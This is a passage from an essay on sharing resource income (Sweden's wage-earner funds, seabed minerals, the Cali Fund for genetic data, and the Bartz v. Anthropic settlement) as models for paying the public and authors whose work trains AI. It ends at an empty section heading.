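The five funds were worth 20.1 billion kronor at the end of 1991. Researchers disagree about how well the funds had done, largely because their figures end in different years. Each fund was supposed to pay the pension system 3% a year after inflation. The funds were 7.7 billion kronor ahead of this target at the end of 1989, but 2.3 billion behind two years later, after share prices had fallen. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, used figures up to 1989 and found that the funds had generally met their financial objectives.

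Westerberg's figures cover the funds to their end and are less favourable. The national audit office put the funds 5% below the most comparable share index and calculated that buying bonds would have left them with 20% more money. Another agency put them only 1.5% behind the market and found that a fund that matched the market would also have missed the pension target. Whyman (2004), in *An Analysis of Wage-Earner Funds in Sweden*, judged the financial results favourably and disputed the audit office's calculations. On any of these accounts, the funds did at most slightly worse than the market, even though their boards were union-led and the union members on them had never managed investments professionally.

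The funds had very little influence. Together they owned 2.6% of the Stockholm stock exchange, and typically held 1% to 3% of the votes in a company. In 1990 one fund, a large investor in the clothing company H&M, proposed an outside candidate for the company's board, and the majority owner refused. The fund's head said it had come to resemble a traditional investment company, and Meidner agreed that this was true of all five.

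The funds' effect on investment is harder to determine. They put about three-quarters of their money into listed shares, mostly in the largest companies, and when a fund buys such shares from another investor, the company receives nothing. Only about 4% went to unlisted firms, which were more likely to need the capital. Ikebe attributes Swedish companies' heavy investment in the rest of Europe in the late 1980s to financial deregulation rather than the funds.

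The funds also seem not to have produced the wage restraint Feldt hoped for. Carlsson (1984), in *Ett år med fonderna*, expected prices to rise by more than 8% that year, although the government had aimed for less than that over two years. He asked when the funds would ever moderate workers' demands, if not in their first year. One year is a short test, but the metalworkers' union had signed a separate pay agreement in 1983, so the national bargaining that the funds were meant to support was already breaking up.

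### Abolition

By early 1991 the Social Democrats themselves had proposed merging the funds into the pension system. They lost the election that September, and a centre-right government under Carl Bildt abolished the funds. It gave about 14 billion kronor to foundations that pay for scientific research and 6.5 billion to a new state pension fund that invests in small and medium-sized Swedish companies.

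Westerberg found that the government chose these uses partly to compensate companies for the taxes they had paid, since industry would benefit from the research. It also wanted to prevent any later Social Democratic government from bringing the funds back. If it had divided the money equally among Sweden's 8.6 million people, each would have received about 2,300 kronor, or roughly $400.

### Why it failed

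Westerberg argues that the employers' refusal to compromise united their members and pushed the Social Democrats to soften the plan repeatedly. Ikebe points out that the party had weakened the plan by February 1978, two months before the employers' first organised campaign, and attributes the change to the party leaders' belief in private ownership. Warner, in *What is it actually about?*, also studies the party's decisions and describes the mobilisation as asymmetric, meaning that one side fought much harder.

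Ikebe's dates are strong evidence about the original plan. Palme and Feldt may have anticipated a fight with business, but the objections they raised in private meetings were mostly their own. The employers' campaign explains more about the later funds, which were so unpopular by 1991 that hardly anyone defended them.

That campaign's strongest appeal was to fear of union power. Opponents of union-run funds outnumbered supporters by 10 percentage points in 1976, before the campaign began, and by 39 points in 1982. The sociologist Walter Korpi, himself a Social Democrat, suggested that all citizens should elect the boards, as they elect parliament. Meidner and Hedborg disagreed because they wanted workers to control their own work, and the party leaders thought Korpi's idea looked too much like nationalisation. A fund based on AI's debt to the whole public would have no reason to give unions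 most of the seats, so it could avoid the objection to union power, though people might fear control by politicians just as much.

The funds also paid nothing to individuals. When LO surveyed 18,000 members in 1975, 95% wanted to use the dividends collectively, but the respondents had joined study groups on the plan. By 1981 the new president of the metalworkers' union was demanding a direct financial benefit for each worker. No Swede lost a payment when the Bildt government closed the funds. A yearly cheque might have given the funds more defenders, although Alaskans receive cheques and still lost more than half of the amount due under their formula.

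Capital flight is a poor explanation, because the 1983 funds were too small to be worth fleeing and Sweden never tried the original plan, under which it might well have been a serious problem. Meidner's group acknowledged that owners might sell in panic, stop investing or report their profits in another country, and suggested estimating a multinational's Swedish profit from its worldwide profit. The group relied partly on Sweden's controls on moving money abroad, which the government removed later in the 1980s. A gradual plan like Meidner's would also give an AI company decades to move abroad.

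The original plan was also vulnerable because it was slow. Sweden then held an election every three years, so the plan would have had to survive about twelve of them before the funds owned half of a typical company. The plan also came just as the profits it was meant to share were disappearing. Wages rose by 40% between 1974 and 1976, exports fell, and the state was soon rescuing shipyards and steelworks. Voters worried about their jobs had little reason to care who owned the excess profits.

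## Sharing the deep seabed and genetic data among all nations

The funds in Alaska, Norway and Sweden each served the people of one state or country. Governments have also tried to share income from deep-seabed minerals and genetic data with all of humanity. By late 2026, no company had paid a royalty on seabed minerals, and companies had paid a total of $7,085 for genetic data.

### The common heritage of mankind

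Potato-sized nodules of nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese ore lie loose on the floor of the deep Pacific, four to six kilometres down. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that the countries with the best technology would divide the seabed among themselves, and proposed treating it as the "common heritage of mankind". He estimated that an international agency could earn about $6 billion a year by 1975, from offshore oil as well as nodules, and spend most of it on poor countries. A year later the General Assembly set up a committee and asked for a study of how such an agency might work, according to a history by the International Seabed Authority (2022).

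Locke would probably have let miners keep the nodules they collect, as he thought people owned the acorns they gathered under an oak. He called the ocean "that great and still remaining common of mankind" and held that a fisherman owns what he catches there. Pardo's principle replaces that rule with joint ownership, so a miner needs the other owners' consent, as Ana would have needed Ben's if they had owned their land jointly from the start.

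The Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, turned the principle into law. Its *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* bars any state or company from appropriating any part of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and gives all rights in its minerals to "mankind as a whole". The International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. It grants contracts to miners and must share the proceeds fairly among countries, with particular attention to the poorest. No other widely accepted treaty comes as close to Paine's claim on behalf of the whole human race.

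The Authority was also supposed to have its own mining company, the Enterprise. An applicant for a mining site had to survey an area big enough for two mines of equal value. The Authority would keep one half for the Enterprise or a developing country, and the applicant could mine the other. Since the Authority chose which half to keep, the applicant had no reason to hide the better one, and the Authority did not have to pay for prospecting.

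### How rich countries got new terms

President Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982, and Britain and West Germany also stayed out. They objected more to the mining terms than to the principle of common heritage. The table compares those terms with the ones in the United Nations' 1994 *Agreement relating to the implementation of part XI*.

| | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
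| The Enterprise's first mine | Member states lend half the cost without interest and guarantee loans for the rest | No duty to pay; the Enterprise must begin with joint ventures |
| Technology | Miners must sell the Enterprise their technology if it cannot buy any elsewhere | No duty to sell |
| Output | A ceiling tied to growth in nickel consumption | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Payments by miners | $1 million a year from the start, then 5% to 12% of the metal's value, or a lower charge plus a share of profit | Rates similar to those for mining on land, which the Authority would set later |
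| Voting | The largest investors cannot block a decision | Any three of the four largest investors can block one |
| Later changes | A review conference could change the system for everyone by a three-quarters vote | No such conference |

By late 1993 sixty countries had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force a year later, but nearly all were developing countries. They would have had to run the Authority and finance the Enterprise without the states that had the money and the mining companies. Metal prices had also fallen, so nobody expected to mine soon, and the developing countries agreed to the changes.

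Amending the convention would have been slow, so negotiators did not change its text. Instead, the 1994 agreement lists provisions of the convention that "shall not apply". Members read the two documents together, and the agreement prevails if they conflict. A country that joins the convention now also accepts the agreement.

Most rich countries then joined. The convention has 169 member states plus the European Union, according to the International Seabed Authority (2025). The United States, the most important country the developing countries were trying to satisfy, signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention. By giving up a subsidised company and a right to technology, the developing countries did gain the other rich states as members, and those states now pay much of the Authority's budget.

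The Enterprise has never mined anything. By 2025 the Authority had signed about 30 exploration contracts but had not finished its rules for mining, so it had no royalties to share. Even successful mines would bring in modest sums. If a mine sold $1 billion of metal a year and paid 12%, the highest charge in the 1982 convention, the Authority would collect $120 million, or about 1.4 cents for each person on Earth.

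### Oil and gas beyond 200 nautical miles

A coastal state has exclusive rights to the minerals within 200 nautical miles (370 km) of its shore. These rights extend further where its continental shelf does. Landlocked and poor countries objected in the 1970s that this would shrink the common heritage. States with wide shelves kept their rights but agreed in return to share some of the income from the part beyond 200 nautical miles.

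Under Article 82 of the United Nations (1982) convention, a state pays nothing on a site for the first five years of production. In the sixth year it pays 1% of the value or volume of the site's output, and the rate rises by one point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year, where it stays. Developing countries that are net importers of the mineral are exempt. The money goes through the Seabed Authority to the convention's members, and the poorest and landlocked countries have a special claim.

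The table applies the schedule to two imaginary oilfields that each produce $1 billion of oil in their first year. One keeps producing at that rate, while the other's output falls by 10% a year, which is more like a real field.

| Year of production | Rate | Payment, steady field | Payment, declining field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 6 | 1% | $10 million | $6 million |
| 9 | 4% | $40 million | $17 million |
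| 12 | 7% | $70 million | $22 million |
| 20 | 7% | $70 million | $9 million |
| All 20 years | | $840 million | $223 million |
| Part of the oil's total value | | 4.2% | 2.5% |

The low early rates help investors recover their costs, but they also exempt a field in the years when it produces most.

No state is known to have made payments under Article 82, because no field beyond the limit has been producing for long enough. Canada may be the first to owe them. Norway's Equinor has planned for years to develop the Bay du Nord field, about 500 km off Newfoundland, but postponed the project in 2023. If the field began producing in 2031, Canada would make its first payment for 2036, more than half a century after it agreed to the principle.

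Even so, Article 82 is a better model for sharing AI income than the Enterprise. The duty falls on a government, which can already tax the company that earns the money, so no world body has to collect from businesses. But its payment schedule would need to change, because developers replace their models within a year or two, and a five-year exemption for each new model would exempt all of them.

### American permits for international waters

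In 1980, Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which let the government license American miners while diplomats were still negotiating. It came with a tax of 0.75% of the metal's value to cover what the country might owe under a future treaty. The tax expired in 1990, before anyone had mined.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing under that law, including for seabed that the convention treats as belonging to mankind. He also asked for a report on whether an international system for sharing the benefits was feasible. The licences would not require companies to pay the Seabed Authority anything.

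The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within a week. It already had exploration rights from the Authority, partly over sites reserved for developing countries. It got the rights to those sites through Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people that sponsored its application to the Authority. The reserved sites thus mainly gave a foreign company access to the ore, although Nauru would be paid for its sponsorship.

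In September 2026, the US government planned to begin issuing deep-sea mining permits within months (Edstrom, *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits*, 2026). By then the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency in charge, had certified The Metals Company's application to explore. Two conservation groups sued, saying NOAA had not let the public see the supporting documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expected a decision by mid-December on both its exploration licence and its permit to mine (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Another applicant, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., told investors in June that it had passed an early check (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep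 Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

The United States argues that a treaty cannot bind a country that never joined it, and that mining the high seas is a freedom, like fishing there. Opponents answer that almost every other country has accepted the common heritage principle for decades, so it now binds everyone as customary law. The United States replies that it has objected to the mining rules throughout, and that international law generally excuses a state that has objected consistently from the start. No international court has ruled on the question.

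The other members can put pressure on companies that mine outside the convention, because they have promised not to recognise rights to minerals obtained that way. The Metals Company has worked with a smelter in Japan, which is a member. If Japan refused the nodules, the company would have to find refineries and buyers elsewhere, and an American permit would be worth less. This pressure works only if members are willing to give up the metal, and many of them want supplies that do not come from China.

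AI companies are more exposed to this kind of pressure because they earn money from customers all over the world. A country that wanted a share of their income could make payment a condition of selling there, just as the European Union already requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A small, poor country could not do this alone, because the companies would lose little by leaving.

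### Genetic data

Genetic data have much more in common with the training corpus than nodules do. Scientists around the world read the genetic code of plants, animals, fungi and microbes, then post the results in databases that anyone can search for free. One person's use of a sequence doesn't leave less of it for others. Mongabay (2024) reported that drug, biotechnology and cosmetics companies had used these databases without paying, and that many had made large profits from the resulting products.

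Under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, each country controls access to the living things in its territory. A company that wants to collect a plant in Peru needs permission and has to agree on what Peru will receive in return. Open databases let companies avoid this bargain, because companies often need only an organism's genetic sequence. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine without a sample of the virus, within two days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic code.

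Governments could in theory have extended the permission system to sequences, but a company may compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries to design one enzyme that may match none of them. Dividing the income among those countries would raise the same problem as with interchangeable authors, since the enzyme would be about as good without any one of the sequences. Researchers also feared that requiring a permit for every download would ruin the databases.

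In 2024 the convention's members, meeting in Cali, Colombia, agreed instead that companies using sequence data would pay into a common fund according to their size, regardless of which sequences they used. The Cali Fund began operating in February 2025.

### What the Cali Fund asks for

The suggested payment is 1% of a company's profit or 0.1% of its revenue. It applies to industries that depend heavily on genetic data, such as drugs, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, and AI services that work with sequences. A company should pay if, averaged over three years, it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Universities and public databases pay nothing.

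The table shows what three imaginary companies would owe. The start-up has more than $20 million in assets, so its sales are enough to bring it into the scheme.

| Company | Revenue | Profit | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug maker | $10 billion | $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
| Seed breeder | $1 billion | $50 million | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Biotech start-up | $60 million | Loss of $100 million | $0 | $60,000 |

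A company owes the same amount under either rate when its profit is 10% of its revenue. If its profit margin is higher and it is allowed to choose, it will pay on revenue, so the drug maker would pay $10 million. Its customers would hardly notice if it passed on the whole cost, because a $100 medicine would cost 10 cents more.

The fund's designers said it might raise $1 billion a year, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). At 0.1%, that would require payments on $1 trillion of sales. The world's drug companies sell more than that, so the arithmetic was reasonable, provided that most of them paid.

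At least half of the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities, to spend on needs they identify themselves. The rest supports conservation, mainly in developing countries. The claim belongs to humanity as a whole, but unusually, only some people receive the money. A bank clerk in Toronto has as much right as anyone to the common heritage but gets nothing, while a community that looks after a forest may receive a grant. Huang and Siddarth's proposal that AI companies help maintain the digital commons follows similar reasoning.

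The payment is voluntary. The 2024 decision says companies "should" contribute and invites governments to pass laws or offer incentives to get them to do so. Pakhi Das of the conservation group Plant-for-the-Planet told the news agency AFP that no country had such a law or was discussing one.

### Receipts of $7,085

By 20 October 2026, three companies had contributed, according to The Straits Times. The British firms Prozomix and TierraViva AI gave $5,000 and $1,000, and the Belgian firm E-BIOM gave $1,085. Two others had pledged a total of $3,571. At the suggested rate of 0.1% of sales, a $5,000 payment implies sales of $5 million, a tenth of the fund's threshold. It therefore seems that most of the contributors are firms that were never expected to pay, and that the large drug and cosmetics companies have given nothing.

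IFPMA, the drug industry's main international federation, blames the fund's design, saying that it overlaps with existing laws and rests on wrong assumptions about how companies discover medicines. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) describes documents in which the federation called for a "radical rethink" of the reasons for the fund. The industry has an obvious interest in paying less, but double payment is a real problem, since a company that has already paid Brazil for a plant might also have to pay the fund for using the plant's sequence. Companies also want certificates of payment that national governments will honour.

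A company with competitors has little reason to pay first. The drug maker in the example would pay $10 million, while rivals that paid nothing could use the same databases. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, made this point to AFP, but she also thought it was too early to call the fund a failure.

The fund's designers might have seen a warning in an older treaty on crop seeds. It came into force in 2004 and calls for companies to pay a small share of their sales in some cases, but the first such payment, about $119,000 from a Danish seed company, came only in 2018.

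### What the 2026 conference decided

The biodiversity convention's members met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. In the final days, ministers still had to settle whether companies should pay on all their revenue or only on revenue from products that used genetic data, according to the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*. They also disagreed about whether to issue certificates immediately and whether to start paying out money.

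Charging for particular products would be fairer to a company like the seed breeder if only one of its fifty varieties had drawn on the databases. But someone would then have to establish which products had used sequence data, and a company could keep poor records to pay less. The fund's designers had avoided tracing money to its source when they decided whom to pay, but they faced the same problem when they decided how much each company owed.

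Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reported that countries approved all the major texts at the end of the conference. The text on genetic data that the conference's president put to them, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the rates of 1% and 0.1% and created no duty to pay. A working group would report to the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028, if there is funding for it to meet. A study would examine payment by product, and contributors would receive annual certificates on a trial basis.

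The text also contained a formula for dividing and paying out the fund's money before 2028 if the fund first reached $150 million.

| Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developing countries and former communist economies | $67.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | $7.5 million |
| Governments, by the importance of each country's biodiversity | $52.5 million |
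| Governments, in equal amounts | $15.0 million |
| Governments, with more for poorer countries | $7.5 million |

The fund had been collecting about $350 a month, a pace at which it would take about 35,000 years to reach $150 million. The CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups, wanted the scheme to do more than raise additional money. In Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), it demanded that the countries and communities where genetic data originate have a say in how others use the data.

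The convention's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), reported nearly $2 billion in new funding for biodiversity and did not mention the Cali Fund. Most of the items it listed came from governments, development funds and private investors. They are giving or investing the money voluntarily, and nobody has accepted a debt to the people whose species the data came from, so in Paine's terms the money is still charity.

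### Why global claims collect so little

Neither the Seabed Authority nor the Cali Fund can tax anyone. The Authority can set a price for a contract, but a miner can now try to get a permit from the United States instead. The Cali Fund can offer companies only a certificate in return for their money. Under both schemes, only national governments can force a company to pay, and they would be sending the money abroad while their own companies complained about foreign competitors.

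States that stay out make this worse, and the United States has joined neither convention. Many of the largest drug companies are American, as are OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA. A world fund for AI income would therefore depend on a government that has refused to join either scheme, unless other countries collected the money from the companies' sales abroad. At the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1%, OpenAI and Anthropic would together owe about $108 million a year on their present revenue, or little more than a cent per person worldwide. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Companies and governments may worry more that the rate will rise once they accept the principle.

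Benefits from genetic data are hard to trace to a source, and benefits from AI would be too, but the lack of anyone able to compel payment is probably the larger problem for both. The origin of a nodule or a barrel of oil is known, yet the schemes for sharing the proceeds have collected even less than the Cali Fund. That is partly because those industries have hardly started, while drug companies have sold products based on genetic data for decades.

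Sharing also gets harder once there is money to distribute. The Seabed Authority must pay governments, some of which would spend the money badly or steal it. Paying people directly would be impractical because no register lists everyone alive and a bank transfer would cost far more than the one or two cents each person would receive. Indigenous groups have therefore pressed for a way to receive Cali Fund money without going through national governments. Under the president's text, payments could go through a government or through institutions that the communities choose, but only as national law allows.

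One global scheme, for influenza, has collected substantial money. Laboratories around the world send flu viruses to a network that the World Health Organization coordinates, and vaccine makers need fresh samples every year because the virus keeps changing. Since 2012, the companies that use the network have paid about $28 million a year towards global preparedness for a flu pandemic. There are only a few dozen of these companies, and they depend on an organisation that could stop supplying them.

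The owners of the existing training corpus have no such leverage, but the makers of new material might. Developers want new journalism, scientific results and code, and a group of countries that controlled access to enough of this material could ask for payment. But the group would have to restrict material that is now open, and students and small researchers would lose access unless it exempted them. Facts are also harder to withhold than flu viruses, because once a newspaper has published a story, a developer can learn it from anyone who repeats it.

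## Payments to authors whose work trained the models

Authors whose books a developer has already copied have less leverage than the influenza network, but some of them can sue. In 2024 three American writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, which settled the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Lawyers on both sides call this the largest copyright recovery in American history, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*.

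### What Anthropic copied

In early 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use*. Anthropic also bought printed books in bulk, mostly second-hand, then cut them up and scanned them. It kept pirated and purchased books together in a permanent "research library", according to the US Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*.

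In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on these acts separately. He held that training on the books was fair use, copying that American law permits without a licence, because it used them for a very different purpose. Scanning a purchased book was also fair use, since Anthropic had only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. But building a library from pirated copies was not fair use, and he sent that claim to trial.

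The authors had complained that Claude, Anthropic's model, would flood the market with rival books. Alsup answered that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write, accepting the developers' comparison of a model to a cook who learns from library books. He did not decide what would follow if Claude repeated the authors' text to users, because they had not alleged that it did.

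### Who receives the money

American law lets the owner of a registered copyright claim a fixed sum for each work without proving any loss. The usual minimum is $750, and the maximum is $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For the 482,460 books in the case, the total could have ranged from about $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled two months after the ruling, for about $3,100 a book.

The court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) limits the money to books on a fixed list. Each book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its owner had to register it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The list equals about 7% of the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded, although some of those copies were duplicates. Several Italian publishers, including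 Garzanti and Longanesi, asked the court to widen the case, but it refused because they were not parties to the settlement. Owners of books off the list can still sue. In *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), Authors Alliance judged that the most substantial objections came from such outsiders.

The lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees, and the judge awarded them $101.6 million. Rights holders claimed 449,731 of the books. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), filed by the authors' lawyers, calculated a first payment of $2,203.56 for each, or about 70% of the total. These payments were scheduled for the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, and *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported that they had started to arrive. The last $450 million was due in September 2027, but Anthropic's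 stock market flotation made it due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

A self-published author keeps the whole payment. For most other books, the default is an even split with the publisher, so a novelist might receive about $1,500. For educational books, the contract determines the split. PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026) reported that a textbook writers' association told the judge the process for settling disputes was confusing and favoured publishers.

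### What the settlement leaves undecided

The settlement did not put a price on training. Anthropic says it trained none of its commercial models on anything from the two pirate libraries. No trial tested that statement, but even if it is false, Alsup had already held that training was lawful. Under his ruling, Anthropic could have bought one second-hand copy of each listed book, scanned it and trained on it without owing the authors anything. At $10 a copy, the books would have cost less than $5 million.

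Other courts need not follow Alsup, and because the parties settled, no appeal court reviewed his reasoning. The settlement did not give Anthropic a licence. The authors gave up their claims over past copying but kept any claims about what Claude writes and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Some objectors wanted a licensing scheme, credit for sources in Claude's answers, or the deletion of models. The judge said these requests went beyond the case.

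*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that some authors consider the payment small compared with the threat they see from generative AI. The settlement does not compensate them for that threat, since a novelist receives the same amount whether their sales collapse or double.

### The 2021 memo

The lawsuit also made public a memo titled "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers", which Anthropic's leaders discussed in the summer of 2021, around the time of the Library Genesis download. RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new forms of shared ownership, quotes the memo's opening complaint that big AI companies use the labour of many scattered people, keep the profits, and eventually make that labour obsolete.

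The memo proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company. People whose data had trained it would hold equity in proportion to their contribution and receive a fraction of the profits. The memo called this "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age". Companies would grant the shares voluntarily at first, the practice would become a norm, and eventually people would have a legal right to the shares.

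The predictions were that otherwise AI companies would grow more unpopular but keep taking data, creators would become angry and try to restrict access to their work, and governments would crack down, probably on AI in general. RadicalxChange thinks all of this is now happening. The first two predictions have held up well, since many websites now block crawlers. The evidence for a crackdown is mixed, because European regulation has grown while Alsup's ruling made training legally safer in the United States.

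RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026) credited the memo's framework to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but the group later wrote that the memo's author was unknown and that Amodei had commented in the margins. Amodei mentioned "collective action problems or blunt government action" as reasons the plan might fail. A company that gave away part of its profits would have to compete with others that trained on the same material for free. Drug companies that use open genetic databases have the same reason not to be the first to pay the Cali Fund.

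No AI company has adopted the plan. Anthropic still has little profit to share, but one percent of its stock is now worth about $14 billion, more than nine times the settlement.

### Compulsory licences and a ruling in Munich

A law that makes every developer pay removes the disadvantage of paying before competitors do. In December 2025 a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a licence that would be mandatory for both authors and developers. Developers could train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access, and would pay a percentage of their revenue once they started selling the model. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and a single central body made up of rights holders' organisations would collect and distribute the money.

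Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and wanted developers to be allowed to train on lawfully available material without paying. The committee's plan is a working paper for public comment, so it does not oblige developers to pay. India would have to amend its Copyright Act to create that obligation.

European authors can already opt out of commercial data mining, but a Munich court went further in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, since simple prompts produced them almost word for word. It held that storing them in a model's weights was copying and that the data-mining exception did not cover it. A week earlier, however, the High Court in London had held that an image generator's weights did not contain copies of the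 pictures it was trained on. Both were first-instance rulings, open to appeal.

The Munich reasoning helps authors whose work a model can repeat. These are mostly famous authors, because models memorise text that appears many times online. A model may learn just as much from an obscure writer's essays without being able to repeat a line of them. India's licence would cover that writer too, though her payment would depend on how the central body divided the money.

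### Why contributions are hard to price

Some developers already buy licences. OpenAI's five-year agreement with the newspaper publisher News Corp is worth more than $250 million, and Google pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, according to Quartz (2026). These prices mostly reflect bargaining power, since a large publisher can sue or withhold future articles and a single writer can do neither effectively. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 public deals and found that most of the value went to the companies that gather the data, while the royalties documented for creators rounded to zero.

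Buyers also know more than sellers about what an archive is worth, as He, Yang and Zhao (2026) point out. A developer can train small models with and without an archive to see how much it helps, but the archive's owner cannot. Suppose two newspapers each ask $60,000 because neither knows what its archive is worth. The developer finds that one archive would add $100,000 to its income and the other $20,000, so it buys only the first and keeps the $40,000 difference.

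*Market Design for AI* (2026) uses an economic model with many creators and one AI company, and finds that even under strict copyright, the company pays creators too little for them to put enough effort into their work. The effect is worst for the most original creators.

Shapley values for individual works take too much computation to calculate, and the copyright scholar Matthew Sag argues that there is no reliable way to trace a model's answers back to particular works. He argues that a collecting society for AI, modelled on those for music, would therefore mostly pay large rights holders who already have deals. The central body in India's plan might have the same problem.

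Even a perfect method would produce very small payments if it spread the money widely. About 6 billion people use the internet.

| Pool | Amount | Equal share per internet user |
|---|---|---|
| Google's yearly payment to Reddit | $60 million | 1 cent |
| The *Bartz* settlement | $1.5 billion | 25 cents |
| 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's yearly revenue | $10.8 billion | $1.80 |
| 1% of Anthropic's shares | $14 billion | $2.33 |

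Payments based on contribution would be unequal. Someone who wrote a hundred times as much as the average user might get $180 a year from the third pool, but most people would then get less than $1.80.

### Pricing by type of source

In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, the economist Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez argue that developers exaggerate the difficulty of setting fair rates and already have the two measurements they need. Scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model improves as developers add data and computing power, indicate how much of the model's value comes from data. The data mixture, the proportions in which a developer combines its sources, shows how much each type of source matters.

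The following example uses invented figures and a very simple version of the calculation. A model earns $1 billion, and the developer's tests suggest that 1% more data would raise its value by 0.2%. If every word earns what the last words added:

data's share = 0.2% ÷ 1% = 20%, or $200 million

The developer has nine times as many words of forum comments as of journalism, but it finds that the model works best when journalism makes up 30% of the training text. It therefore repeats the articles and leaves out some of the comments.

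| Source | Words available | Share of mixture | Payment | Per million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalism | 1 trillion | 30% | $60 million | $60 |
| Forum comments | 9 trillion | 70% | $140 million | About $16 |

A reporter who has published a million words would receive $60, and someone who has posted 10,000 words of comments would receive 16 cents. Nobody has to trace an answer to its source or retrain the model without the reporter's articles. The measurements also take fairly little compute. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, by researchers at Apple, shows that a few small training runs are enough to estimate the best mixture for a large model.

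The method is workable, but it favours the developer. It prices all the data by what the last words added, which is little once a corpus is huge, even though the model would be worthless without any data. When data, computing power and labour are all essential, the Shapley value would give data a third of the income, or $333 million in this example. The method also needs an estimate of how much income better performance brings in, because scaling laws measure only performance.

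Mixtures are also an imperfect guide to value. Adding computer code to a mixture can make a model better at mathematics, so the value of one source depends on which others are present. A developer that had to pay according to its mixture could use less of the expensive sources and more synthetic text. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because developers publish only broad categories of training data, so the scheme would need auditors with access to training records.

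### Bargaining as a group

Weyl and Castro Fernandez offer a way to divide the money, but developers would still need a reason to pay it. RadicalxChange proposes letting authors bargain together. Suppose a hundred newspapers cover much the same events. If one refuses a licence, the developer loses almost nothing, so it can offer each newspaper very little. If all hundred refuse, the developer might lose $50 million of income, and the group could ask for a large part of that. However, American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices, and even a risk of prosecution can stop writers from organising.

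RadicalxChange therefore wants Congress to pass a narrow exemption. Qualifying groups of rights holders could negotiate jointly with large developers, and an arbitrator would set binding terms if the talks failed. Congress made a similar exemption in the Capper–Volstead Act of 1922, which lets farmers sell through cooperatives because a farmer facing one big buyer has little power alone. The Trump administration's legislative framework for AI also recommends letting rights holders negotiate together.

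RadicalxChange says the exemption would work without settling whether training is fair use. That seems right only if developers cannot avoid arbitration. If Alsup's view prevails and bargaining is voluntary, a developer facing a strike by novelists can buy their books and scan them. Journalists and website owners are in a better position because they can put new work behind a login.

Supporters of collective bargaining worry more about what happens without it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) warns of an "ecological collapse" of the information commons if people no longer have a reason to contribute to it. But a powerful group of publishers could set prices that only the richest developers could afford. ProMarket (2025) expects ordinary licensing deals alone to have that effect, and prefers a statutory or collective licence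 open to every qualified developer on the same terms. India's plan comes close to this, but it takes away an author's right to refuse.

### Authors and everyone else

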